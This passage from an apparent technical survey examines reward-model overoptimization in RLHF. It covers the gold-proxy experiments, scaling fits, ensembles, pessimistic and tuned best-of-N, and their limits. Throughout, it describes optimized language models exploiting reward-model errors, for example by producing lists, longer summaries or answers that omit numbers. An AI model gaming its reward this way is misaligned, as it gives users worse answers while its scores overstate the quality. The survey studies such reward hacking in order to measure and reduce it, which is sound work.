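A developer can instead have people carefully judge the winning answers to a random sample of prompts. With the same variances, 16 answers per prompt, and judgment noise of standard deviation 1, judging 100 winners would measure the overestimate of 1.25 to within about 0.13. This would also reveal systematic errors that the judges do not share. If the reward model learned from hurried annotators to overrate confident answers, judges who check the facts will find the error, but equally hurried judges probably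 will not.

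## Experiments that optimize against a reward model with a known true reward

A hundred careful judgments can measure how much one reward model overestimates at one strength of selection. Tracing how true value changes as selection gets stronger takes far more judgments, especially for reward models of many sizes. Even distinguishing a win rate of 52% from 50% takes about 2,500. People also can't score outputs fast enough to follow a training run, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out. The paper's most realistic test used GPT-4o instead of people to compare outputs.

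Most researchers replace the human labelers with another reward model, called the gold reward model, and treat its scores as the true values. The gold model labels pairs of answers, and the researchers train a proxy, usually a smaller model, on those labels. They optimize against the proxy and then score the resulting answers with the gold model, so they can calculate exactly how much the proxy overestimates each one.

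This method can't show whether people would agree with the gold model. The proxy and the gold model may also make some of the same mistakes, since both are language models trained on similar text. Shared errors cancel when the two scores are compared, so the proxy's overestimate by human standards could be larger than the measured gap.

### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold model and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and kept 10% of the pairs for validation. In most experiments, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the answers. On the gold scale, its answers have a mean score of 0 and a variance of 1.

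One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold model's scores for riddle answers are imperfect too.

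Single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. The gold score first rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these formulas:

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted numbers, and this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The researchers found both formulas by trial and error. They chose the one for best-of-N using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested it at N = 60,000, or 10 nats, where its predictions were accurate. They did not test the formula for reinforcement learning on data collected after they had chosen it.

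The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the highest gold score would be 1.25, reached at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. The score would return to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls more gradually, reaching zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

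### What α and β measure

The proxy scores rose roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues interpreted the gap between the proxy's slope and α as regressional Goodhart, a loss that is present from the start. They attributed β mostly to extremal Goodhart, the damage from moving away from the training data.

Independent normal noise would give a β of about zero, so the fall in the gold score must have another cause. With normally distributed scores, the ideal trained model shifts the whole distribution upward without changing its spread, and a shift of x standard deviations has a KL divergence of x²/2 nats. The average score therefore rises by √2·d standard deviations, and the gold score rises by a fixed fraction of that, T/(T + S), so both are straight lines when plotted against d. For best-of-N the curves are almost straight, since the rise in the average score divided by d is 1.28 standard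 deviations at N = 2 and 1.35 at N = 60,000.

That cause need not be extremal, because heavy-tailed noise, or noise that is larger for bad answers, can make the true reward fall even if no answer lies outside the range of the training data. β can also be positive when the true reward never falls. If half of all answers are worth 1 and half are worth 0, with normal noise, selection can raise the average by at most 0.5. The curve must therefore flatten, and fitting d(α − βd) to it over a wide range of d gives a positive β.

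A formula for gentle optimization makes the problem clearer. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derived the first two terms of the gain in true value along the ideal path:

gain ≈ A·d + B·d²

This has the same form as the best-of-N formula, with A in place of α and −B in place of β. The coefficients are

A = √2 × (covariance of true value and score) / (standard deviation of the score)

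B = E[J·Z²] − (2/3) × E[J·Z] × E[Z³]

where J is an answer's true value minus the average, Z is its score in standard deviations from the mean, and E denotes an average over the original model's answers. The first term of B is negative if answers with unusually high or low scores tend to be worse than average. The second corrects for a lopsided distribution of scores. Both are zero under independent normal noise. Since B depends only on the original answers, the curve can bend downward without any change in the relation between score and true value.

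The proxy's slope is √2 times the standard deviation of its scores, so by the formula for A, the ratio of the two slopes is the slope of the regression line among ordinary answers. Any error in the proxy's scores for ordinary answers can flatten that line and widen the gap between the slopes. If the annotators overrated long answers, their bias would therefore count as regressional Goodhart along with the random noise.

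This interpretation is weaker still for reinforcement learning. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the fitted curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so α can't be its initial slope. α is the gold score at d = 1, where log d is zero. Measuring KL divergence in bits instead of nats would change α by an amount that depends on β, without changing the curve. The slope of the proxy score is also poorly defined, because Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted the proxy scores well.

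Their results on model size are another reason to doubt that the loss divides into a regressional part and an extremal part. Under independent normal noise, α should be proportional to the correlation between score and true value, so more accurate reward models should have a higher α. For best-of-N, α did change smoothly with the size of the reward model, but for reinforcement learning a single α fitted every size, even though the larger reward models were more accurate. The formulas describe the measured curves well, but the division is an interpretation, because nobody measured the two parts separately.

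### Larger models and more comparisons

For both methods, β fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reward model's size. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, perhaps because its answers were better to begin with, but it did not overoptimize more. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two language model sizes.

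Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold scores and reduced the overestimate, but α and β showed no clear pattern. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same data four times did not.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the missing pattern with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The researchers tested best-of-N with up to 8,192 answers on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. This peak was roughly a constant plus a multiple of √(log M), where M is the number of labeled pairs. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with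 99.0% for a formula using log M and 80% for one using √M. The results therefore establish that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, but they don't establish the exact formula.

Aouad and colleagues also proved an upper limit for a simplified case in which true values are independent and normal with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ·√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K is the straight line that normal scores follow. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the rest. The best anyone can do is pick the best of those answers, and the largest of 2M normal draws averages less than √(2 log 2M). If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%.

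The proof doesn't fully explain the measurements. It assumes that comparisons give no information about answers outside them, but the researchers tested their proxies on new answers to new prompts, where any gain comes from generalization. The proof also doesn't explain why the gold score would fall, because its proxy is the posterior mean, and optimizing that beyond the useful range would waste effort but do no harm.

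### The KL penalty

Gao and colleagues studied the KL penalty in separate reinforcement-learning experiments, using a language model and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. Their other reinforcement-learning experiments had no penalty. The gold score depended only on how far the language model had moved from the original. A stronger penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At any given distance, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores, so the proxy overestimated the gold score by more.

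In this experiment, limiting drift could prevent the fall in quality, but the penalty did not make the scores more trustworthy at the distance reached, so a developer would still have to correct the forecast. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their training algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update can move the model from its recent versions, and they could not explain why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

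### Retraining the reward model in rounds

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the optimized model's outputs, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues predicted the effect by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. If each of k rounds covers a distance of d/k, the total is

gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The rounds of retraining add β·d·log k, which does not involve α, so Gao and colleagues concluded that retraining leaves the regressional part of the loss unchanged. But this conclusion follows from the assumption that α is constant. If the developer keeps the old comparisons and adds new ones, the reward model should also become less noisy on ordinary answers.

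The formula is also very optimistic. For k rounds, it equals k times the score of a single round at distance d/k, so it implies that four rounds could reach a peak four times as high as one round. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter language model, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive at those divergences, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

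The best method trained each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarted the language model from its original version. This differs from the procedure in the formula because distances do not add up when the model restarts. Continuing from the latest model is closer to the formula's procedure, but it worked badly. Models that had overoptimized early did not recover, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Wolf and colleagues did not estimate α for each round, so the prediction about the regressional part remains untested.

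### Accuracy as a predictor of overoptimization

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning the fraction of pairs in which it prefers the better answer. If noise were independent and normal, accuracy would determine how much of a score to believe. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, set up this calculation and solved it numerically, but there is also a simple formula. For two random answers, the difference in score and the difference in true value have a correlation of √(T/(T + S)). Two normal quantities with correlation ρ and mean zero have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Solving for the shrinkage factor gives

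T/(T + S) = cos²(π × accuracy)

| Accuracy on random pairs | Fraction of a high score that is real |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.90 |

To test this, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model served as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. They then optimized against every proxy, either by picking the best of up to 1,280 answers or by using reinforcement learning.

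Many pairs were far from the predicted curve. When the gold model was the one trained on unaltered labels, gold scores hardly fell as selection got stronger, as expected with independent normal noise. But gold scores fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy, when the gold model was trained with 15% of the labels reversed. Wen and colleagues suspect that other types of Goodhart failure are responsible. The choice of gold model alone can determine whether such an experiment finds overoptimization, so any result from a single gold model warrants caution.

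Accuracy still partly predicted the quality of the optimized outputs, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning (1 would be perfect agreement). For best-of-N, accuracy was most predictive when the test pairs contrasted a middling answer with a poor one. For reinforcement learning, the best pairs contrasted a top answer with a middling one, probably because training pushes the language model towards answers that rank near the top.

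*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is optimal for best-of-N, which uses only the ranking. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, likewise found that its accuracy scores were a good guide for best-of-N but not sufficient for choosing a reward model for training. Even best-of-N results are hard to predict for reward models that have to match individual users' preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks, and the best had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with reinforcement-learning results.

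A more accurate judge can train a worse model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories by repeatedly having a judge pick the better of two drafts. Judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the gold model more often than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight settings, the model trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. One reasoning judge also trained a better model when its accuracy was 79% than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82%.

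The gold model in this study also gave only verdicts, so it may have favored the same kinds of stories as the verdict-only judges. A different language model compared 80 pairs of stories and chose the one from the verdict-only side 42 times, which is close to chance.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, proved that a sufficiently low average error on the test data guarantees a good optimized model. But they also proved that for any fixed level of average error, however low, there are realistic data distributions for which a reward model with that error produces a model far worse than the best one. Their proof also covers training with a penalty for drift.

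If the reward model overrates one worthless answer in a million by 1,000 points, this adds only 0.001 to the average error. A language model that gives this answer 10% of the time raises its average score by about 100 points, with a KL divergence of only 1.1 nats. A KL penalty would have to be very strong to outweigh that gain, and would then suppress most useful changes too.

This worst-case result doesn't measure how often real reward models have such errors. A guarantee for every data distribution would require the average error to be very small compared with the probability of the rarest answers the optimizer can reach. A language model can write so many different answers that no realistic test set could show the error is that small.

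### Tests with human judgments

The same rise and fall has appeared when people judged the outputs. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization models against an early reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and had labelers compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, labelers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually their preferences fell as its predictions rose. The decline is therefore not just a product of using a gold model, although this test covered one task and far fewer conditions than Gao and colleagues' experiments.

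Choi and colleagues used existing datasets in which several people had rated each summary, translation or story. In most tests, the proxy was one person's ratings and the true value was the average of the others' ratings. They estimated A and B on 30% of the items, then predicted how much human-rated quality would rise in the remaining items if they gave high-scoring ones more weight. Including B reduced the average prediction error by 6% to 34%, so the curvature matters even for gentle selection.

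Choi and colleagues' main tests stopped at a KL divergence of 0.10 nats, and a wider check on summaries stopped at 0.20. Choosing the better of two answers takes 0.19, so these tests covered too little optimization to show whether quality eventually falls. In a separate test, they trained a language model and used another reward model as the judge. The gain was about half of what the ideal path would give at the same KL divergence, so even a correct formula for that path can overstate what actual training achieves.

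## Tests of ensembles, pessimistic scores and limits on selection

Shrinkage corrects the forecast, but it does not change which answer is chosen if all the scores are equally noisy. To raise the true value of the chosen answer, a developer has to make the scores less noisy, find out which scores are the noisiest, or select less strongly.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. Suppose K reward models have equally noisy scores, and that part of the noise is common to all of them while the rest is independent. If a developer averages their scores,

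noise variance of the average = shared variance + independent variance / K

The table shows what this does to the best of 16 answers when true values and each model's noise both have variance 1.

| Reward models averaged | Shared part of the noise variance | Winner's true value | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | none | 1.61 | 0.32 |
| 5 | half | 1.40 | 0.84 |
| very many | half | 1.44 | 0.72 |

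Averaging improves both the choice and the forecast, but only to the extent that the members' errors differ. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for language models optimized against an average score. As the ensemble grows, the optimized model converges to the one optimized for the average reward, which still includes any bias the members share.

Disagreement between the members measures only the independent part of the noise. In the third row, a developer who treated the disagreement as all of the noise would shrink the average score by a factor of 0.91 instead of the correct 0.63. They would then forecast a value of 2.03 for the winner, which is worth 1.40.

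A developer can replace the mean of an ensemble's scores with the lowest score, or with the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. When the scores have independent normal noise of equal variance, the minimum is a worse guide than the mean. For five scores with noise variance 1, the minimum has a noise variance of 0.45 and the mean 0.20. The minimum is useful when one model occasionally makes a huge mistake. If one of five models overrates an answer by 10 points, the mean rises by 2 points but the minimum hardly changes.

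### Ensembles tested with a gold reward model

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three rules in the kind of experiment that Gao and colleagues had introduced. Their gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, labeled pairs of answers written by a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They then trained five proxy reward models on the same labels, varying only the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. The proxies in the main experiments had 44 million parameters each.

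With unaltered labels, the gold score of the answer selected from 12,500 was up to about 30% higher with an ensemble than with a single reward model, whichever rule the researchers used to combine the ensemble's scores. With 25% of the labels reversed, the gain was up to about 75%. In that case, the gold score eventually fell when the researchers used the mean of the ensemble's scores, but not when they used the minimum or penalized disagreement.

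These percentages make the ensembles look somewhat better than they are. They compare final scores at N = 12,500, where overoptimization had already lowered the single reward models' results. A developer who had stopped at a smaller N would have gained less from switching to an ensemble. The percentage change in a reward model's score also depends on where the score's zero point is set.

In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced the fall in the gold score but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the fall without noticeably lowering the final gold score. With a single reward model, preventing the fall required a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, which also used a single reward model, the KL penalty had worked no better than stopping training early.

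Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five scores differed during training. With noisy labels, the variance between the scores grew about 2.5-fold when the language model optimized the mean, but only about 20% with a penalty for disagreement. This suggests that optimizing the mean led the language model to answers that some of the reward models overrated, and that the penalty prevented much of this.

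Four or five reward models gave most of the benefit. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the computation further by giving one reward model three output layers. Reinforcement learning with this model reached gold scores similar to those reached with three separate reward models.

### Errors that all the members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For each task, they trained five reward models from each language model, giving 25 per size. Two of the three tasks used human preferences as training data rather than labels from a gold model.

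The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. For summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But given the same 16 outputs, two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different ones first more than half the time. The output a reward model ranked first also scored higher under other reward models from the same pretraining run than under those from different runs. Ensemble members that start from the same pretrained model, as in Coste and colleagues' ensembles, therefore share some of the errors that get an answer selected.

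Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often the summary chosen by reward model score beat one from the original language model, as judged by a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. The win rate was 85.3% for the average single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% for an ensemble from five runs. The ensemble from five runs also did better when the judge was PaLM-2, a Google language model that was not trained on those data. In dialogue, with PaLM-2 as the judge, both kinds of ensemble beat single reward models, but the differences between the ensembles were not significant. Averaging the members' scores usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the minimum was generally worse.

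Some overoptimization remained in reinforcement learning. PaLM-2 detected more of it than the larger reward model did, probably because the larger reward model shared some of the proxies' errors.

Combining scores cannot remove a mistake that every member of the ensemble makes. After reinforcement learning with a five-run ensemble, about half of the answers in the dialogue task were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. On the third task, where the reward models scored factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

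Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members score close calls differently but extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. In the earlier example of answer length, if only the first 500 extra words help, an answer with 1,000 extra words should get 5 points for its length, but the reward models will give it between 9 and 11. Their scores differ by at most 2 points, but all are at least 4 points too high.

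### Whether disagreement rises away from the training data

A penalty for disagreement improves the choice only if disagreement is greater where the scores are less reliable. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) makes this a condition for using such a penalty. It also points out that ordinary training treats a preference held with 51% confidence the same as one held with 99%, which makes the uncertainty estimates less accurate. It recommends keeping a record in the data of how confident the annotators were.

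Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed log of past actions, often assume the condition holds. *UNIQ* (2026), for example, cites evidence that ensemble members agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The evidence for language reward models is less encouraging.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten output layers trained in the same way on top of one language model. Their scores for the same answers differed substantially, and constant differences between their scales did not explain this. This shows that the layers disagree, but not that they disagree most where the errors are. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), two ensemble methods gave about the same uncertainty for ordinary chat and for each of five specialized datasets unlike the training data. The paper's own reward model, which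 outputs a distribution instead of a single score, distinguished the unfamiliar data better, though its developers ran the comparison.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Two are ensembles that share most of their parameters. The third, dropout, switches off random parts of one network and measures how much its output changes. The fourth applies Bayes' rule to the final layer, which gives

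uncertainty = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

Here z is the list of features that the language model computes for an answer, and H records how much the training comparisons varied along each feature. The formula extends the variance formula for a fitted line to many dimensions. The uncertainty is large if an answer has strong features that hardly varied in the training data. The formula can still fail on unfamiliar answers. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs often produce weak signals in a network's later layers, and if z is small, the estimated uncertainty will be small too.

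None of the four methods was best in every setting. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, especially for methods that leave the language model's parameters fixed. Those methods did much better with a starting model already trained to score answers. Larger models tended to be more overconfident, which limited the benefit of size.

*RewardUQ* tested uncertainty estimates on benchmark pairs, without optimizing against them. Estimates that are right on average for such pairs can still be too low for the answers an optimizer picks. A pessimistic score is itself noisy, so choosing the answer with the highest score favours answers whose value is overestimated or whose uncertainty is underestimated.

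### Coverage and pessimistic best-of-N

A developer who can't tell which scores are unreliable can still limit how strongly the system selects. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied how well a system can do when the reward model has a known mean squared error, ε², on the original model's answers.

Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely as before, so the mean squared error among the chosen answers is at most N·ε². Their average error is therefore at most √(N·ε²). If true values lie between 0 and 1 and the typical error ε is 0.01, this limit is 0.1 for N = 100. For N = 10,000 it is 1, which is no help because it spans the full range of true values. Huang and colleagues proved that in some cases the loss does grow about this fast.

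A small N has a different drawback, because the original model may not write a good answer in so few attempts. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, C. They divide each answer's probability under a better model by its probability under the original, then average these ratios over the better model's answers. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, and the better model gives only those correct answers, each 20 times as often. C is then 20.

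In the worst case, every method loses at least about √(C·ε²) compared with the better model. Even with the best choice of N, best-of-N can only guarantee a loss of at most about (C·ε²)^(1/3). With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants and logarithms, these losses are 0.04 and 0.13. Best-of-N can guarantee the smaller loss if the largest ratio is close to the average, but the largest can be much higher. For example, if a better model gives answers with a ratio of 2 in 99.9% of cases and 1,000 in the rest, the average is 3 and the largest is 1,000.

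Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, aims to give each answer the probability

original probability × max(0, (score − λ)/β)

The developer sets β, and λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The system draws N answers, scores them and estimates λ from the scores. It then considers the answers one at a time, accepts each with probability proportional to (score − λ), and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns a random answer. The name comes from the theory of pessimistic scores, but the algorithm does not estimate the uncertainty of any score.

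Suppose that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02. Then λ is 0.8, so the system never chooses an answer from the bottom 80%, and it makes the highest-scoring answers ten times as likely as before. Drawing more answers does not change these probabilities. In the earlier example, where true value rises with rank but the top 1% of answers are worthless, the pessimistic rule's choices have an average true value of 0.84, compared with 0.51 for best-of-64.

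The same caution leads to worse answers when high scores are trustworthy. If true values and noise are independent and normal, each with variance 1, and the developer applies this rule to the ranks of the scores, the chosen answers have an average true value of 1.17, compared with 1.66 for best-of-64.

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on questions with checkable answers. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over the original model, Phi-3-Mini, for the pessimistic algorithm and then for best-of-N.

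| Reward model | School mathematics | Multiple-choice mathematics and chemistry | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ARMO-RM | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The pessimistic algorithm did better in eight of the 12 cases and trailed by less than one point in the other four, although many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers used the best β they found for the pessimistic algorithm but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. The theory suggests that a well-chosen N might have removed much of the difference, because the largest probability ratio equals the average one for questions with right and wrong answers, as in the example where C is 20.

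### Tuning the strength of selection

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, developed a way to find the best N. Their procedure, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both scores and true values. It converts the scores to ranks and finds the N that satisfies

∫ r(u) · (1 + N log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

where r(u) is the average true value at rank u. The left side is the derivative of best-of-N's expected true value, so the equation holds where a slightly larger N would make no difference. In the example with the worthless top 1%, it gives an N of about 9.5.

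HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which draws one of N answers at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). A λ of zero gives a random choice, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. At the best λ, true value and score have zero covariance among the selected answers, so favouring high scores slightly more would gain nothing. A third method, Best-of-Poisson, uses a random number of answers and requires no training. If scores are evenly spread, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the ideal KL-penalized model's at the same average score.

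Khalaf and colleagues claim that for any bounded true value, the result of best-of-N either moves in one direction or has a single turning point as N grows, but this is not true in general. Suppose answers are worth 1 if they rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The average result rises to 0.61 at N = 3, falls to 0.05 at N = 45 and then climbs towards 1. The claim holds if r(u) has at most one turning point, as the theorem of Gui and colleagues implies. Without that condition, the equation can have several solutions, and one of them may be the worst N instead of the best.

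In one test, the researchers took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy score fall as the true score rose among the top 5%. From about N = 50, tuned soft best-of-N did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-N. They also trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a gold reward model. Tuning found the peak in cases where the gold score rose and then fell, but choosing an answer at random was best when any selection made the answers worse.

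Tuning avoids the decline after the peak, but it cannot make the reward model rank answers better. It also needs true values for the highest-scoring answers, which are rare in a random sample. Of 1,000 labeled answers, only about ten are in the top 1% by score, yet at N = 64 the selected answer comes from that top 1% about half the time. The measured value at the chosen setting is also likely to be too high, because the developer chose the setting with the highest measured value. The budget cap of Gui and colleagues also needs labeled outcomes. It helped on the few tasks where the reward models were bad and made little difference on the others.

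### Adapting to the tail of the scores

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the strength of selection for each prompt using only the scores. They scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1, then measure how closely the top K of them approach 1:

κ = average over the top K answers of log((1 − score of answer K + 1) / (1 − its own score))

K is about the square root of N. A large κ means many answers score close to the maximum. Hsu and colleagues call this a heavy tail, which differs from heavy-tailed noise, where a few errors lie far from the rest.

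They then set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is typically the median κ across prompts, and draw an answer with probability proportional to

(1 + (α − 1) × score/λ)^(1/(α − 1))

As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential rule of soft best-of-N. At α = 2, the weight is linear in the score. If λ is 0.1 and two answers score 1 and 0.5, the first is 148 times as likely as the second to be selected under the exponential rule, 2.9 times as likely at α = 1.5, and 1.8 times as likely at α = 2.

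The researchers tested the method with three language models and four reward models on mathematics and science questions with checkable answers, and with a gold reward model on general instructions. As N rose to 1,024, the true value under best-of-N often rose and then fell, while under the pessimistic rule it levelled off early. Best-of-Tails did better than both in some settings, such as competition mathematics with Mistral-7B and Gemma-RM, and about as well as one of them in others.

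The early levelling-off may partly reflect how Hsu and colleagues define the pessimistic rule. Their formula makes an answer's weight proportional to its score and leaves out the threshold λ that Huang and colleagues subtract. An answer that scores 1 is then never more than twice as likely to be selected as one that scores 0.5, however many answers the system draws. If the experiments used this version, their results understate what the original algorithm can do.

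A more basic problem is that κ describes the scores, not their errors. Many scores close to the maximum could mean that the reward model is overrating answers, or that the language model has written many good ones. Because κ₀ is the median, half of all prompts get an α of 1.5 or more even if the reward model is excellent. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that κ is unreliable when N is below 50 and can be misleading when the scores form several separate clusters. Their theory also compares upper limits on the loss under each rule, and the rule with the lower limit may not have the lower loss.

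### What each method requires

A developer can use any of these selection methods without knowing the variance of the noise for each answer, but each method requires a substitute for it.

| Method | What the developer needs | Possible cost when the top score was right | Judge in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of an ensemble | Several reward models with different errors | Extra computing | Gold reward model; larger reward model and PaLM-2 |
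| Minimum, or penalty for disagreement | The same, and disagreement that tracks error | Rejects a good answer that one model underrates | The same |
| Pessimistic best-of-N | A good β, which depends on coverage and average error | Often picks a lower-scoring answer | Checkable answers |
| HedgeTune | True values for a sample that includes top-scoring answers | Little, if the sample shows that strong selection is safe | Gold reward model |
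| Best-of-Tails | Scores for about 50 answers or more, and settings for λ and κ₀ | Unneeded caution on many prompts | Checkable answers; gold reward model |

No main result relies on human judgments of the chosen answers. Where answers could be checked, the check could not share the reward model's errors, but these results cover only mathematics, science and similar questions, where developers need a reward model least. For helpfulness or style, other models judged the answers, and they may favor lists and long summaries as much as the proxies do.

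Selecting less strongly can lead to better choices even if the scores of the chosen answers still overstate their quality. In the example with independent normal noise, the pessimistic rule picks answers with an average score of 2.33 and an average true quality of 1.17, so a developer who reports the scores as estimates of quality will still overstate it by a factor of about two.
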